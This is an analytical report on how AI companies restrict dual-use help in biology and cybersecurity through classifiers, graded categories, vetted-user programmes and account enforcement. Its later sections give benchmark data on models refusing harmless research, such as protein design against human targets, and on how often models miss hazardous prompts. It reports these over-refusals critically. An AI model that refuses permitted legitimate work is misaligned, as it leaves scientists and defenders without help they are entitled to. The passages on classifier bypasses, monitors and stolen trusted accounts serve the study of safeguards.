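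They disagree more deeply about proofs of concept, short programs that show how to exploit a flaw. After the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order. Stamos told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that a proof of concept can serve as a blueprint for an attack but also helps a security team understand how to protect its systems. He said only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous chain of attacks. A rule based on his distinction would allow proofs of concept and restrict autonomous attacks, whereas Anthropic's classifiers are meant to act earlier, by blocking exploit development.

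Nearly 150 security leaders had signed the letter by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Experts also feared that companies would respond to government pressure by removing abilities that defenders already rely on. The letter opposed an export order, so signing it did not necessarily mean endorsing any particular classifier rule. But its central argument was that the order took the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it, and that argument applies equally to a company that blocks widely available help.

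Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, had read the Amazon research that led to the order. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the research showed ordinary defensive work, and that removing this ability would make a model worse at fixing bugs and checking the repairs. She describes defence as a continuous loop of finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix. If a classifier interrupts any step, the defender has to do that step another way.

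Moussouris also offers a precedent for an overly broad definition. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among countries on export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list, in wording so broad that it accidentally covered disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. She served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating the text before it won exemptions for defensive work. A company's mistake should be easier to correct, since Anthropic revised its biology classifier in two months, but the company will correct it only if somebody notices and complains.

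AI researchers also criticized the limits on biology. Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, wrote in a post quoted in pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." Anthropic's own results suggest the loss could be considerable. The company said the Mythos 5 version of the model had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold and produced promising candidates for nine of 14 protein targets.

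The same article shows why a narrow rule cannot simply exempt drug design. Anthropic had also tested the model on the outer shells of viruses that carry gene therapies into cells, and warned that the ability could enable the design of dangerous viruses "in the wrong hands". The benefit and the danger both come from the model's advantage over other tools, so measuring uplift helps identify the problem but does not resolve it. For now, Anthropic reserves this work for vetted organisations, which can use its Mythos models.

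An anonymous biologist makes a more fundamental case in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post for Cremieux. The biologist argues that all technology is dual use, so anyone who wants strong government regulation of a new technology must show that its balance of harm and benefit is unusually bad. Anthropic has not shown this to outsiders, because they cannot inspect the questions, settings or answers behind its biological risk tests. The biologist examined a public biology benchmark from the company and reported several errors, including mouse genes in the data for a question about a human organ.

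Errors in one benchmark do not show that the private benchmarks are wrong, and the biologist concedes that some of the criticisms may be mistaken. But the demand for evidence is reasonable if a company uses test results to justify blocking most of a science.

The post is less convincing when it argues that slow laboratory experiments hold biology back more than a shortage of intelligence does. If so, a model gives less help to someone trying to make a weapon, but also to someone trying to make a drug. The argument therefore supports narrow restrictions only if the laboratory obstacles are greater for attackers than for ordinary researchers. They may well be, since a legitimate scientist usually has a laboratory, colleagues and suppliers, but the post does not make that case.

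### When small additions accumulate

A rule that blocks only substantial uplift can fail if an attacker collects many small pieces of help. Suppose a project has ten stages and someone working alone has an 80% chance of completing each, which gives them about an 11% chance of completing all ten. If a model raises the chance at each stage to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 35%. A company that examined each answer separately might not block any of them, because each adds only ten percentage points at one stage, even though together they more than triple the person's chance of success.

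Anthropic's definition for Opus 4 does cover this kind of help, because it concerns extended work and not single answers. The company also considered whether an attacker might ask seemingly benign questions that eventually informed a weapons project. It judged this unlikely because it had designed its classifiers to block such attempts, but that intention is weaker evidence than a test of whether they do. The classifiers' results on WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test suggest they might do this by blocking a great deal of related material as well. If so, some of the protection against accumulated help came from the broad blocking that a narrow definition was supposed to avoid.

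Supporters of narrow restrictions can reply that the worry about small pieces of help adding up has no natural stopping point, since a textbook chapter or a statistics course also adds a little. To decide where to stop, a company needs to know how much help a person gets over a whole project. Anthropic ran trials of this general kind for Opus 4 without the stricter safeguards, and Kaplan said that the model performed significantly better than Google search or earlier models. Repeating such a trial with a narrow classifier would test the objection directly. If participants did no better than those without the model, the small pieces of permitted help probably would not add up to much.

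### Experts and time

A precise rule also takes more work than a broad one. For Opus 4, Anthropic drew on specialists from Deloitte, SecureBio and a Frontier Model Forum workshop. For Fable 5, it needed another round of expert comments and new training data, and it will have to revise the rules again as its models gain abilities. Smaller developers may not have the resources for this.

Retraining a classifier can be quick. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic took 30 to 40 minutes to train a new classifier in response to known bypasses, and another hour or two to evaluate it. The share of successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. However, wrongful blocks increased on some data sets, including from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of advanced biology questions. Anthropic thought that more examples of harmless advanced biology could probably fix this, but somebody has to produce those examples, so making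 a classifier precise again takes longer than tightening it.

Biology also presents a problem that more money would not solve, because the more precisely a company defines the dangerous steps, the more useful its definition becomes to someone looking for them. Anthropic withheld the details of its threat models in 2025 to avoid making attempted misuse more likely. It can publish a detailed list for cybersecurity, where outside researchers can point out entries that seem wrong, but a comparably detailed list for biological weapons would itself be hazardous. As a result, only experts the company has chosen can check whether a narrow biological rule covers the right steps.

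## The case for graded categories and verified users

Broad and narrow rules both set one limit for everyone. Under graded restrictions, a company sorts requests into several levels of danger and decides how to respond based on the level and who is asking. A hospital's security team could then get help that the company blocks for the public, while the most dangerous help would stay blocked for everyone.

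Blocking is worthwhile when p × u × L > (1 − p) × c, which helps explain the appeal of graded categories and verified users. A company with one line has to give the same answer to very different people and requests. Grades allow for differences in u × L, the expected harm from helping an attacker, and vetting lowers p, the chance that the person asking is an attacker. In an invented example, attackers send one in 100 of the public's requests but only one in 10,000 of vetted users' requests.

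| Kind of request | u × L, as a multiple of c | Public | Vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 10 | Help | Help |
| High risk | 1,000 | Block | Help |
| Weapons work | 1,000,000 | Block | Block |

For the high-risk request, the left side of the condition is 10 for the public and the right side is 0.99, so the company should block it. For vetted users, the left side is 0.1 and the right side is almost 1, so the company should help. It should still block the weapons request, because the left side is 100 even for vetted users. The scheme depends on effective vetting, though. If attackers still sent one in 500 of the vetted users' requests, the left side for the high-risk request would be 2, and the company should block it for vetted users too.

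### OpenAI's grades for biology

OpenAI published a graded taxonomy for biology in July 2025, alongside ChatGPT agent. With outside experts, the company had mapped the steps an attacker would need to take and picked out those that were both essential to an attack and easier with AI. The taxonomy has three main categories:

- Biological Weaponization is help that OpenAI associates with real weapons work and considers unlikely to have any legitimate use.
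- High Risk Dual Use Biology is meaningful help with making, altering or spreading a self-replicating biological agent. Research on vaccines and medicines can fall into this category.
- Low Risk Dual Use Biology covers general explanations that would not directly enable someone to do an experiment or obtain materials.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse all weaponization requests and to give only general answers on dual-use topics. The boundary between low-risk and high-risk dual-use content therefore depends mostly on detail. For example, explaining in general terms how a virus infects a cell is low risk, while tailored help with growing the virus is high risk.

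OpenAI's two-stage check enforces the same grades. When a fast topic classifier detects biology, a slower reasoning model assigns the answer to a category. OpenAI ran this check on all of ChatGPT agent's traffic, including users' messages and the model's calls to outside tools.

Splitting the work this way saves computing power. If 50,000 of a million messages concern biology, the reasoning model has to read only those 50,000 and any others that the first stage flags by mistake. The first stage can also be crude, because flagging a harmless message only sends it to the reasoning model for another check. Messages that the first stage misses never reach the reasoning model, so OpenAI set the first stage to catch nearly all biology and accepted many false alarms.

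For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses an additional kind of classifier in higher-risk cases that monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If this activity suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. A false alarm at this point makes the user wait briefly, which is much less annoying than a refusal.

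OpenAI also used the biology taxonomy to flag accounts for human review. A mistake in the definitions can therefore affect both which answers a scientist gets and whether they keep their account.

### Anthropic's grades for cybersecurity

Anthropic's July 2026 list sorts cybersecurity activities into four grades. The top grade, prohibited use, covers activities that offer far more to attackers than to defenders, are overtly criminal, or contribute to a very high degree of harm. Ransomware clearly belongs there. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, which imitates an attack. Low-risk activities lean towards defence, and benign ones, such as analysing logs and planning for disasters, have almost no potential for abuse.

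Some entries in the top grade are techniques that defenders use regularly. One is "defense evasion", or avoiding detection, which a tester might use to check whether a company's monitoring would notice an intruder. Anthropic prohibits these techniques anyway because they could do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks. Anthropic says it may add or remove entries.

The top grades of the two taxonomies therefore affect legitimate users differently. OpenAI's weaponization category is meant to contain only help that hardly any honest biologist would want, whereas Anthropic's prohibited grade includes help that some honest defenders do want and that the company has decided to withhold from them. Limiting the grade to skills with no legitimate use would probably not work in cybersecurity. Anthropic considers every security skill dual use, so the category would be nearly empty.

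The boundaries lower down also differ. In biology, OpenAI separates high from low risk mainly by how actionable the answer is. For penetration testing, Anthropic goes by whether the tester is authorised. A tester who needs a working exploit cannot do the job with a general explanation of how exploits work, so giving a less detailed answer would not help much, and the company has to find out who the tester is.

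A grade also describes only how a company intends to treat a skill. The July list puts reverse engineering of malware (taking malicious software apart to see how it works) in the benign grade. Yet Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* help page warned in October that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis on its generally available models, and told professionals whose work was blocked to apply for verification. For these users, verification partly makes up for classifiers that cannot yet follow the taxonomy closely enough.

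### Who can get more help

Anthropic chose trusted users before it published any graded categories. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its restricted Mythos Preview model so they could secure important software. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a wider release would require safeguards that were both strong and precise, and that as far as it knew, no developer had built them yet.

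Both companies now run application programmes, which the table summarises.

| Programme | Who can apply | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Life-sciences organisations | Higher-risk dual-use help with biology |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Finding flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Models trained for cybersecurity, for authorised vulnerability research and testing |
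| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-sciences researchers | Advanced biology capabilities of Mythos-class models |

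In 2025, OpenAI planned its biology programme for vetted customers in fields such as biodefence. It said it would review their biosafety and security controls and their intended use. Approved users would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but the model would still refuse weaponization requests. In the current programme, OpenAI similarly checks the institution, reviews the intended use, and monitors use afterwards.

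OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains the difference between its two cybersecurity tiers using two layers of protection, an outer system that screens requests and the model's own training to refuse. When OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue in August, it removed the outer screening for GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the trained refusals. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained to refuse less cybersecurity work.

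Applicants to either tier must prove their identity, accept limits on use and agree to monitoring. OpenAI also started more cautiously with Astra, opening Daybreak Blue to a limited set of organisations with its full cyber safeguards in place.

Anthropic previously had one level of verified access to its Opus and Sonnet models. Since October it has had several, and higher levels require more evidence. An individual can get Defense Access with a government identity document. A firm applying for Red Team Access can show a testing accreditation or credit for recently finding a publicly registered flaw. In-house and government testing teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test beforehand. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, and running critical infrastructure is not enough by itself to qualify.

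Every level still excludes denial-of-service attacks, extortion, physical damage, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. These examples mostly describe harmful outcomes, whereas much of the July list's prohibited grade describes techniques. Anthropic may still block some techniques at every level, but knowing who is asking lets it worry less about the technique and more about the damage.

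Verification in one field does not carry over to another. A drug company's security team with Red Team Access still faces the same biology blocks as everyone else. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced in August that the company was setting up a separate programme for life scientists with the US government and had just enrolled the first participants.

Vetted life scientists can now apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2, while the public gets Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, these are the same underlying model, so they differ in their safeguards and in who can use them. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Because the gap is an average over many kinds of work, a virologist could lose far more, though most scientists would not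 notice a difference this small.

### What Daybreak Blue changes for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's tests of Astra provide the best evidence that vetting can let defenders do useful work that safeguards would otherwise block. The company compared how often its models completed security tasks, including red-teaming (simulated attacks on a system), with ordinary safeguards and with Daybreak Blue.

| Task | Sol, ordinary safeguards | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, ordinary safeguards | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
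|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate | 1.5% | 2.0% | not given | 3.5% |

Daybreak Blue also raised both models' completion rates for finding, analysing and patching flaws to 100%. Astra's low scores under ordinary safeguards had little to do with ability, since it could do most of the work once OpenAI changed the safeguards. For at least 89 of every 100 proof-of-concept exploit tasks, completion depended on who was asking. A company that set the same limits for every user would have to deny this help to defenders or offer it to everyone.

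The 3.5% in the last row is the share of what OpenAI calls "arbitrary cyber requests" that Astra fully completes. The test covers advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together and getting around login systems, rather than a random sample of security questions. The low score means that Daybreak Blue blocks most of this work, as OpenAI intends. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of such requests through Daybreak Red, so the second tier allows much more of this work.

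GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialised model, completed only 57.3%, and security researchers who had already passed OpenAI's vetting had complained about its persistent refusals. A company that vets its users well can still fail them if it has not trained the model to help with the work they were approved to do.

These tests measure how much help the model gives, not whether the user should have it. Astra would presumably write a proof of concept just as readily for someone using a defender's stolen account. The increase from 2.4% to 92% is therefore good evidence that Daybreak Blue is useful, but evidence that it is safe has to come from the vetting, account security and monitoring.

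Nearly a quarter of the red-teaming tasks also went unfinished, and OpenAI does not separate refusals from failures of skill. If most were refusals, some legitimate testers will need Daybreak Red. Anthropic likewise warns approved users that its classifiers may still block work their level allows.

### Accounts that look risky

OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, more conservative setting, which it applies to accounts it considers higher risk. For cybersecurity, this setting rules out most of the dual-use help the model would usually give. Astra scored 0.977 out of 1 for safe answers on a similar setting for biology, but that score does not measure how many harmless questions the model refuses under the stricter setting.

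OpenAI may review an account if its user repeatedly tries to chain exploits or asks for actionable biological help that the company does not allow. Automated systems examine the account more closely first, and sometimes a person does too. OpenAI may then monitor the account more heavily, apply stricter blocks, cut off access to its most capable models for that field, or suspend or ban the user. It may also invite the user to apply for trusted access, which is sensible because the user might be a frustrated professional.

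An account's history is useful because a single suspicious request is weak evidence. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are three times as likely as other users to make a certain kind of request. After one such request, the chance that the account is an attacker's is only about 0.03%. After five, if each is independent evidence, it is about 2.4%, roughly 240 times the starting figure, but more than 97 in 100 accounts with the same history would still be harmless. Banning them all would be hard to justify, but a stricter boundary and a closer look would be much easier to defend.

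However, the requests are unlikely to be independent. A penetration tester makes the fifth for the same innocent reason as the first four, so the real chance could be much lower than 2.4%. OpenAI acknowledges that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" that may catch valuable defensive work, and it expanded trusted access partly for that reason.

When many people use one account through another company's software, restricting the account because one of them misbehaves would punish the rest. OpenAI lets businesses attach an identifier to each user's requests so that OpenAI can act against one person. This works only if the business supplies the identifiers, but it has a good reason to do so, since a restriction on the whole account could disrupt its service.

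### Small laboratories, students and foreign researchers

Large organisations usually find it easiest to prove that they are trustworthy because they have compliance staff, company devices and security certificates. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires background checks, controls on outbound network traffic and phishing-resistant logins. A two-person testing firm may do excellent work without having all of these.

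Anthropic offers small testing firms an alternative to the usual credentials. They need at least a year of business registration, public information about their services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work, so new firms and those with only one certified tester don't yet qualify under this alternative. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. Applicants who qualify for a lower level of access can use it while they wait.

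Approval can be quick at the lower levels. AppSec Santa (2026), a practitioner's newsletter, describes how the system blocked a researcher's work one morning and Anthropic approved the researcher that afternoon. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. Fast decisions help honest applicants but limit how much a reviewer can find out about any applicant.

Students have fewer options. A security student with a paid account can apply for Defense Access if the work qualifies, but Red Team Access is only for organisations. OpenAI's biology programme is also only for organisations, so a biology student can join only through a university or employer. Companies could let a verified supervisor vouch for students. Anthropic already does something similar for its discounted science plans, where a principal investigator proves eligibility and then adds the laboratory's other researchers.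 Those plans do not unlock restricted biology, but the same approach might work for granting access to it.

Foreign researchers may be denied access because of where they work, however good their documents are. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the technology or compel access to it. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI is taking steps to restrict access in high-risk jurisdictions. An honest virologist whose government could seize the laboratory's account may therefore not get the help that an equally honest colleague elsewhere receives.

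Supporters of trusted access can reply that an authoritarian government could order a respectable institute to hand over its access to a restricted model, and that checking the scientists' identities would not prevent this. Rejected applicants also keep the generally available models, so they are no worse off than under a single public boundary. But they may be worse off relative to their competitors, especially if approved laboratories can use a much better model for years.

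Companies are also trying to reach people who may never apply. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers $35 million in credits to organisations that work on open-source security. These programmes provide money and expertise that small organisations often lack, but they do little for a capable researcher who cannot pass the vetting.

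A small company can also benefit without its own account. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme that builds its models into products and services that defenders already use. Anthropic lets approved security firms use Claude on a customer's behalf if the firm's staff review the results and the customer never directs the model. A school with no security team could have its systems checked this way. Biologists would gain less from this kind of service because they need to ask their own questions as an experiment develops.

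### Trusted accounts in the wrong hands

Attackers have a reason to steal accounts that give them access to more capabilities. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes compromised trusted identities and approved users who go beyond the work they applied to do. A personal blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), mentions that outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still restricting it to chosen organisations.

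Even a small risk per account becomes serious with enough accounts. If each account has an independent 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one will be compromised is about 2.5% for 25 accounts, 7% for 75 and 63% for 1,000. Anthropic's limits reflect this pattern. An organisation can have up to 25 users with Specialized Access and 75 with Red Team Access, while Defense Access has no default limit. But these limits apply per organisation, so 40 organisations with full Specialized Access would have 1,000 users between them.

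Both companies try to make accounts harder to steal. OpenAI began requiring hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts in September, and Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login for Defense Access from December 15. Anthropic also keeps data from enrolled users by default to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. These measures should stop many thieves, but they offer less protection against an employee who misuses a genuine account.

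Blocking the most harmful help for everyone limits what someone can do with a stolen account. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* that Anthropic blocks prohibited uses for all participants in its programme. A stolen account would then be useful for dual-use work but not for everything the model can do. This protection weakens as a company opens more to trusted users, and Daybreak Red and Specialized Access open a great deal.

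Vetting is harder to rely on in biology than in computer security. The owner of a computer network can authorise a test and will bear much of the damage if it goes wrong, but nobody can give permission on behalf of everyone who might catch an escaped virus. An identity check also does not reveal what a genuine scientist intends, and intent was what was in doubt with the researchers whose accounts Anthropic banned in 2026. Biosafety controls and project reviews are more relevant, but they require expert reviewers and take longer.

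### Who decides who is legitimate

Trusted access also gives AI companies considerable power over other industries. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with access to a restricted model may find flaws that its rivals miss and build products they cannot match, so an AI company's safety decision can also determine which security companies win business.

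The AI companies have commercial interests at stake. Axios pointed out that selective access lets them earn money from powerful models while keeping the most dangerous abilities away from the public, at a time when both companies were considering stock market listings. Anthropic also runs its own scanning product, Claude Security, on Mythos, so it controls access to the model for security firms that may compete with it. None of this shows that either company has treated an applicant unfairly, but an applicant who suspects unfair treatment has little way to check.

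Published criteria reduce the problem. Anthropic asks Red Team applicants for evidence that outsiders can verify, such as an accreditation or an entry in a public registry, so it partly relies on judgements that professional bodies have already made. OpenAI's description of its biology programme mentions institutional verification and use-case review but does not list the documents that would satisfy them. A laboratory would therefore find it harder to tell in advance whether it qualifies, or to argue that OpenAI had made a mistake.

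Government involvement partly answers the objection, because officials have no product to sell. But it complicates access for organisations outside the United States. A foreign power-grid operator, for example, needs approval from a process that includes the US government to get Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members moved to that level without a new review for current models, but new applicants must be reviewed.

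AI companies would still choose where to put a single boundary. But it would treat every user alike, so a badly placed one would draw complaints from large customers as well as small ones. Under trusted access, the customers with the most influence may already have what they need. An applicant refused by Anthropic's cyber programme can apply again after seven days, but to the same company. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

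## What blocking tests show about lost work and missed hazards

A useful test of a company's restrictions, whether broad, narrow or graded, counts both wrongful blocks and missed hazards, because a model can avoid all wrongful blocks by answering everything or all missed hazards by refusing everything. Several groups published such tests in 2026, most of them in biology.

### BioTIER

Marshall and colleagues built BioTIER at SecureBio and ran it on 52 models from ten developers. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and every prompt passed three rounds of expert review.

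| Set | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow range of the most dangerous topics | Nobody, apart from specially vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical DURC | 149 | Dual-use research with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including safe questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

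A model for the general public should therefore refuse 398 of the prompts and answer 144. Each model gets every prompt ten times, as a single message without tools or follow-up questions. A request blocked by the developer's filter counts as a refusal. Otherwise, three small AI models vote on whether the response contains the specific content the prompt asked for. A response that contains it counts as an answer even if it comes with warnings, while one that offers only general or related information counts as a "soft" refusal. This scoring suits rules like OpenAI's, which restrict practical detail more than they restrict topics.

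OpenAI published SecureBio's results for its two most recent flagship models of the time.

| Model | Refused, out of prompts marked for refusal | Answered, out of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

If SecureBio used the published set of prompts, Astra refused about 66 more hazardous prompts than Sol and about five more harmless ones. That ratio would not hold in real use, because BioTIER has nearly three hazardous prompts for every harmless one and real requests are mostly harmless. If ten out of 10,000 biology requests were hazardous, for example, the same refusal rates would mean that Astra refused about two more hazardous requests than Sol and about 370 more harmless ones.

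The figure of 370 is probably too high for ordinary users. Ten of the 24 themes in the harmless set deliberately cover subjects close to the hazardous ones, such as virology, biosafety and bioweapons in general, and most biology students rarely ask about those.

Across the 52 models, the share of hazardous prompts refused ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, and the exceptions were mainly the strictest models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of hazardous prompts and answered the smallest share of harmless ones, at 76.3%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls the trade-off "real but bounded", because the strictest models made most of their mistakes on questions at the edge of dangerous subjects.

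The size of the trade-off also varies between models. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94.9% of the hazardous prompts, almost as many as Sonnet 4.6, but answered at least 86% of the harmless ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro improved between May and July 2026 without a new model. Its refusals of hazardous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points.

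Over the same weeks, GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3% on the hazardous prompts and Grok 4.20 fell from 80.2% to 68.0%, again with little change on the harmless ones. Users may have benefited from these looser settings, but BioTIER could hardly have measured it because both models already answered nearly every harmless prompt.

The averages also don't show where the misses occur. A single theme, which Marshall and colleagues keep anonymous for safety, accounted for 42% to 45% of the hazardous prompts that the four strictest models answered. If the test had used only one category for dangerous biology, developers would have learned that these models refuse about 95% of hazardous prompts, but not which themes the rest came from. Fine categories are therefore useful in a test even if the company's blocking rule is coarse.

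BioTIER does not measure how much harm a refusal prevents. It counts any answer to a hazardous prompt as a miss, even an inaccurate one, so Astra's answers to 17.1% of the hazardous prompts could include serious help or very little. An attacker refused by one model may also try another, and the least cautious model answered about 95% of the hazardous prompts.

Many of the most permissive models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and none of the open-weight models in the study refused more than 47.1%. Developers can train such models to be stricter. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over several kinds of harm, but complies with only 81.5% of harmless requests.

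### OpenAI's own scores

OpenAI also runs its own biology tests, with severe, dual-use and benign requests. The scores below are the share of safe responses or, for benign requests, the share of responses without an unnecessary refusal.

| Requests | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Benign | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

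From Sol to Astra, unsafe responses to severe requests fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, while unnecessary refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. BioTIER also shows a large gain in blocking and a smaller loss of help. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, unnecessary refusals fell sharply and unsafe responses rose slightly. But Astra beats GPT-5.5 on all three rows, so OpenAI reduced both kinds of mistake over two generations.

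Astra scored 97.0% and 99.8% in OpenAI's tests but 82.9% on BioTIER, even though OpenAI measured the model's responses alone and SecureBio tested it with safeguards. Extra safeguards should add refusals, so the gap probably comes from the choice of prompts or from how each organisation marks the responses. OpenAI marks them against its own policy, so if that policy allows an answer that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse, the same answer counts as safe in OpenAI's tests and as a miss in SecureBio's. OpenAI's scores are good evidence that Astra follows OpenAI's policy, but they cannot show that the policy restricts the right answers.

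In 2025 OpenAI published separate scores for the two stages of ChatGPT agent's blocking system.

| Stage | What it has to distinguish | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology from everything else | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Weapons-related or substantial dual-use help from other biology | 0.838 | 0.647 |

About 26% of the conversations the topic classifier flagged were not about biology. The reasoning monitor's mistakes mattered more because it made the final decision. In its test, about 35% of the items it flagged should have passed, and it missed about 16% of the items it should have caught.

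The monitor's task was harder than recognising that a conversation is about biology, which is usually clear from the vocabulary. Deciding whether an answer gives someone substantial practical help requires judging detail and context. OpenAI acknowledged that its policy may sometimes conflict with expert opinion because experts do not fully agree about dual-use technologies.

However, the two rows do not show how much accuracy OpenAI lost by making a finer distinction, because the test sets were so different. OpenAI tested the topic classifier on material resembling its normal traffic and chose a cutoff that would catch at least 95% of the biology. It tested the monitor on deliberately difficult cases, including some that an earlier version had missed and others on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use. The monitor would probably have caught a larger share of the hazards in an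 ordinary sample. For the same reason, the product of the two recall figures, about 0.80, is not the recall of the whole system.

OpenAI also had 16 testers with relevant doctorates try to get dangerous biological help from ChatGPT agent. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and 25 reported that the model had been unnecessarily cautious in a safe conversation. These counts are not error rates, since the testers chose what to submit. But although the testers were looking for missed hazards, they also repeatedly found the model too cautious.

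### Harmless research that models refuse

Two other biology tests found far more lost work than BioTIER did. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design prompts in matched groups of three. The prompts in each group share a task, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a target, and differ only in the target: a human protein with no biosecurity concerns, a protein from a serious pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, or one from a toxin or a strictly regulated agent. The table gives refusal rates for five of the models.

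| Model | Human protein | Serious pathogen | Toxin or regulated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |

Refusals of harmless work more than doubled from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Refusals for the most sensitive targets were already at 100%, so they could not rise.

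Weidener and colleagues judge a model by how much more often it refuses prompts about the most sensitive targets than prompts about human ones. Grok 4.20 does best, with a gap of 78.7 percentage points, and Gemini does poorly, with 13.2. This is a questionable way to score a narrow rule, because the prompts about toxins and regulated agents also describe legitimate research. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin could be developed into an antidote.

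Gemini refused 96% of the time on 15 separate prompts with an openly harmful aim and no protective purpose. Its low score may therefore reflect a rule based more on the purpose of the work than on the target. The score may also reflect weak safeguards, since the same model refused fewer than half of BioTIER's hazardous prompts in May.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* tests AI agents, which work through a task using files and software tools. Its 61 routine tasks come from published research, while its 46 hazardous ones are fictional, with the danger hidden in attached data such as a protein sequence. Nearly all of the 16 combinations of model and harness tested refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones.

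The design of the test partly explains this result. The routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen", and the experts who wrote the hazardous tasks avoided obvious warning signs. Combinations that refused more of the routine tasks also tended to refuse more of the hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that the filters were reacting to wording. Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model examined the data.

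When the benchmark's developers asked the models to judge whether a task should go ahead, instead of asking them to do it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. The gain is small and was measured on few requests, because the filters had blocked so many. The lead developers work at American Wetware and LatchBio, biotech companies with a commercial interest in agents that can do biology without interruption.

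For GPT-5.5, the three tests give very different pictures of how much harmless work a model refuses.

| Test | Harmless material | Refused by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | Mostly short, conceptual questions | about 2% or less |
| *BioSecBench-Refusal* | Analyses from published research | about 44% |
| *RefusalBench* | Protein design with human targets | 57.9% |

The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.5's safeguards hardly affect people who want information explained but often stop people who want practical help with research. A low rate of unnecessary refusals on BioTIER is therefore weak evidence that a protein designer will rarely be refused.

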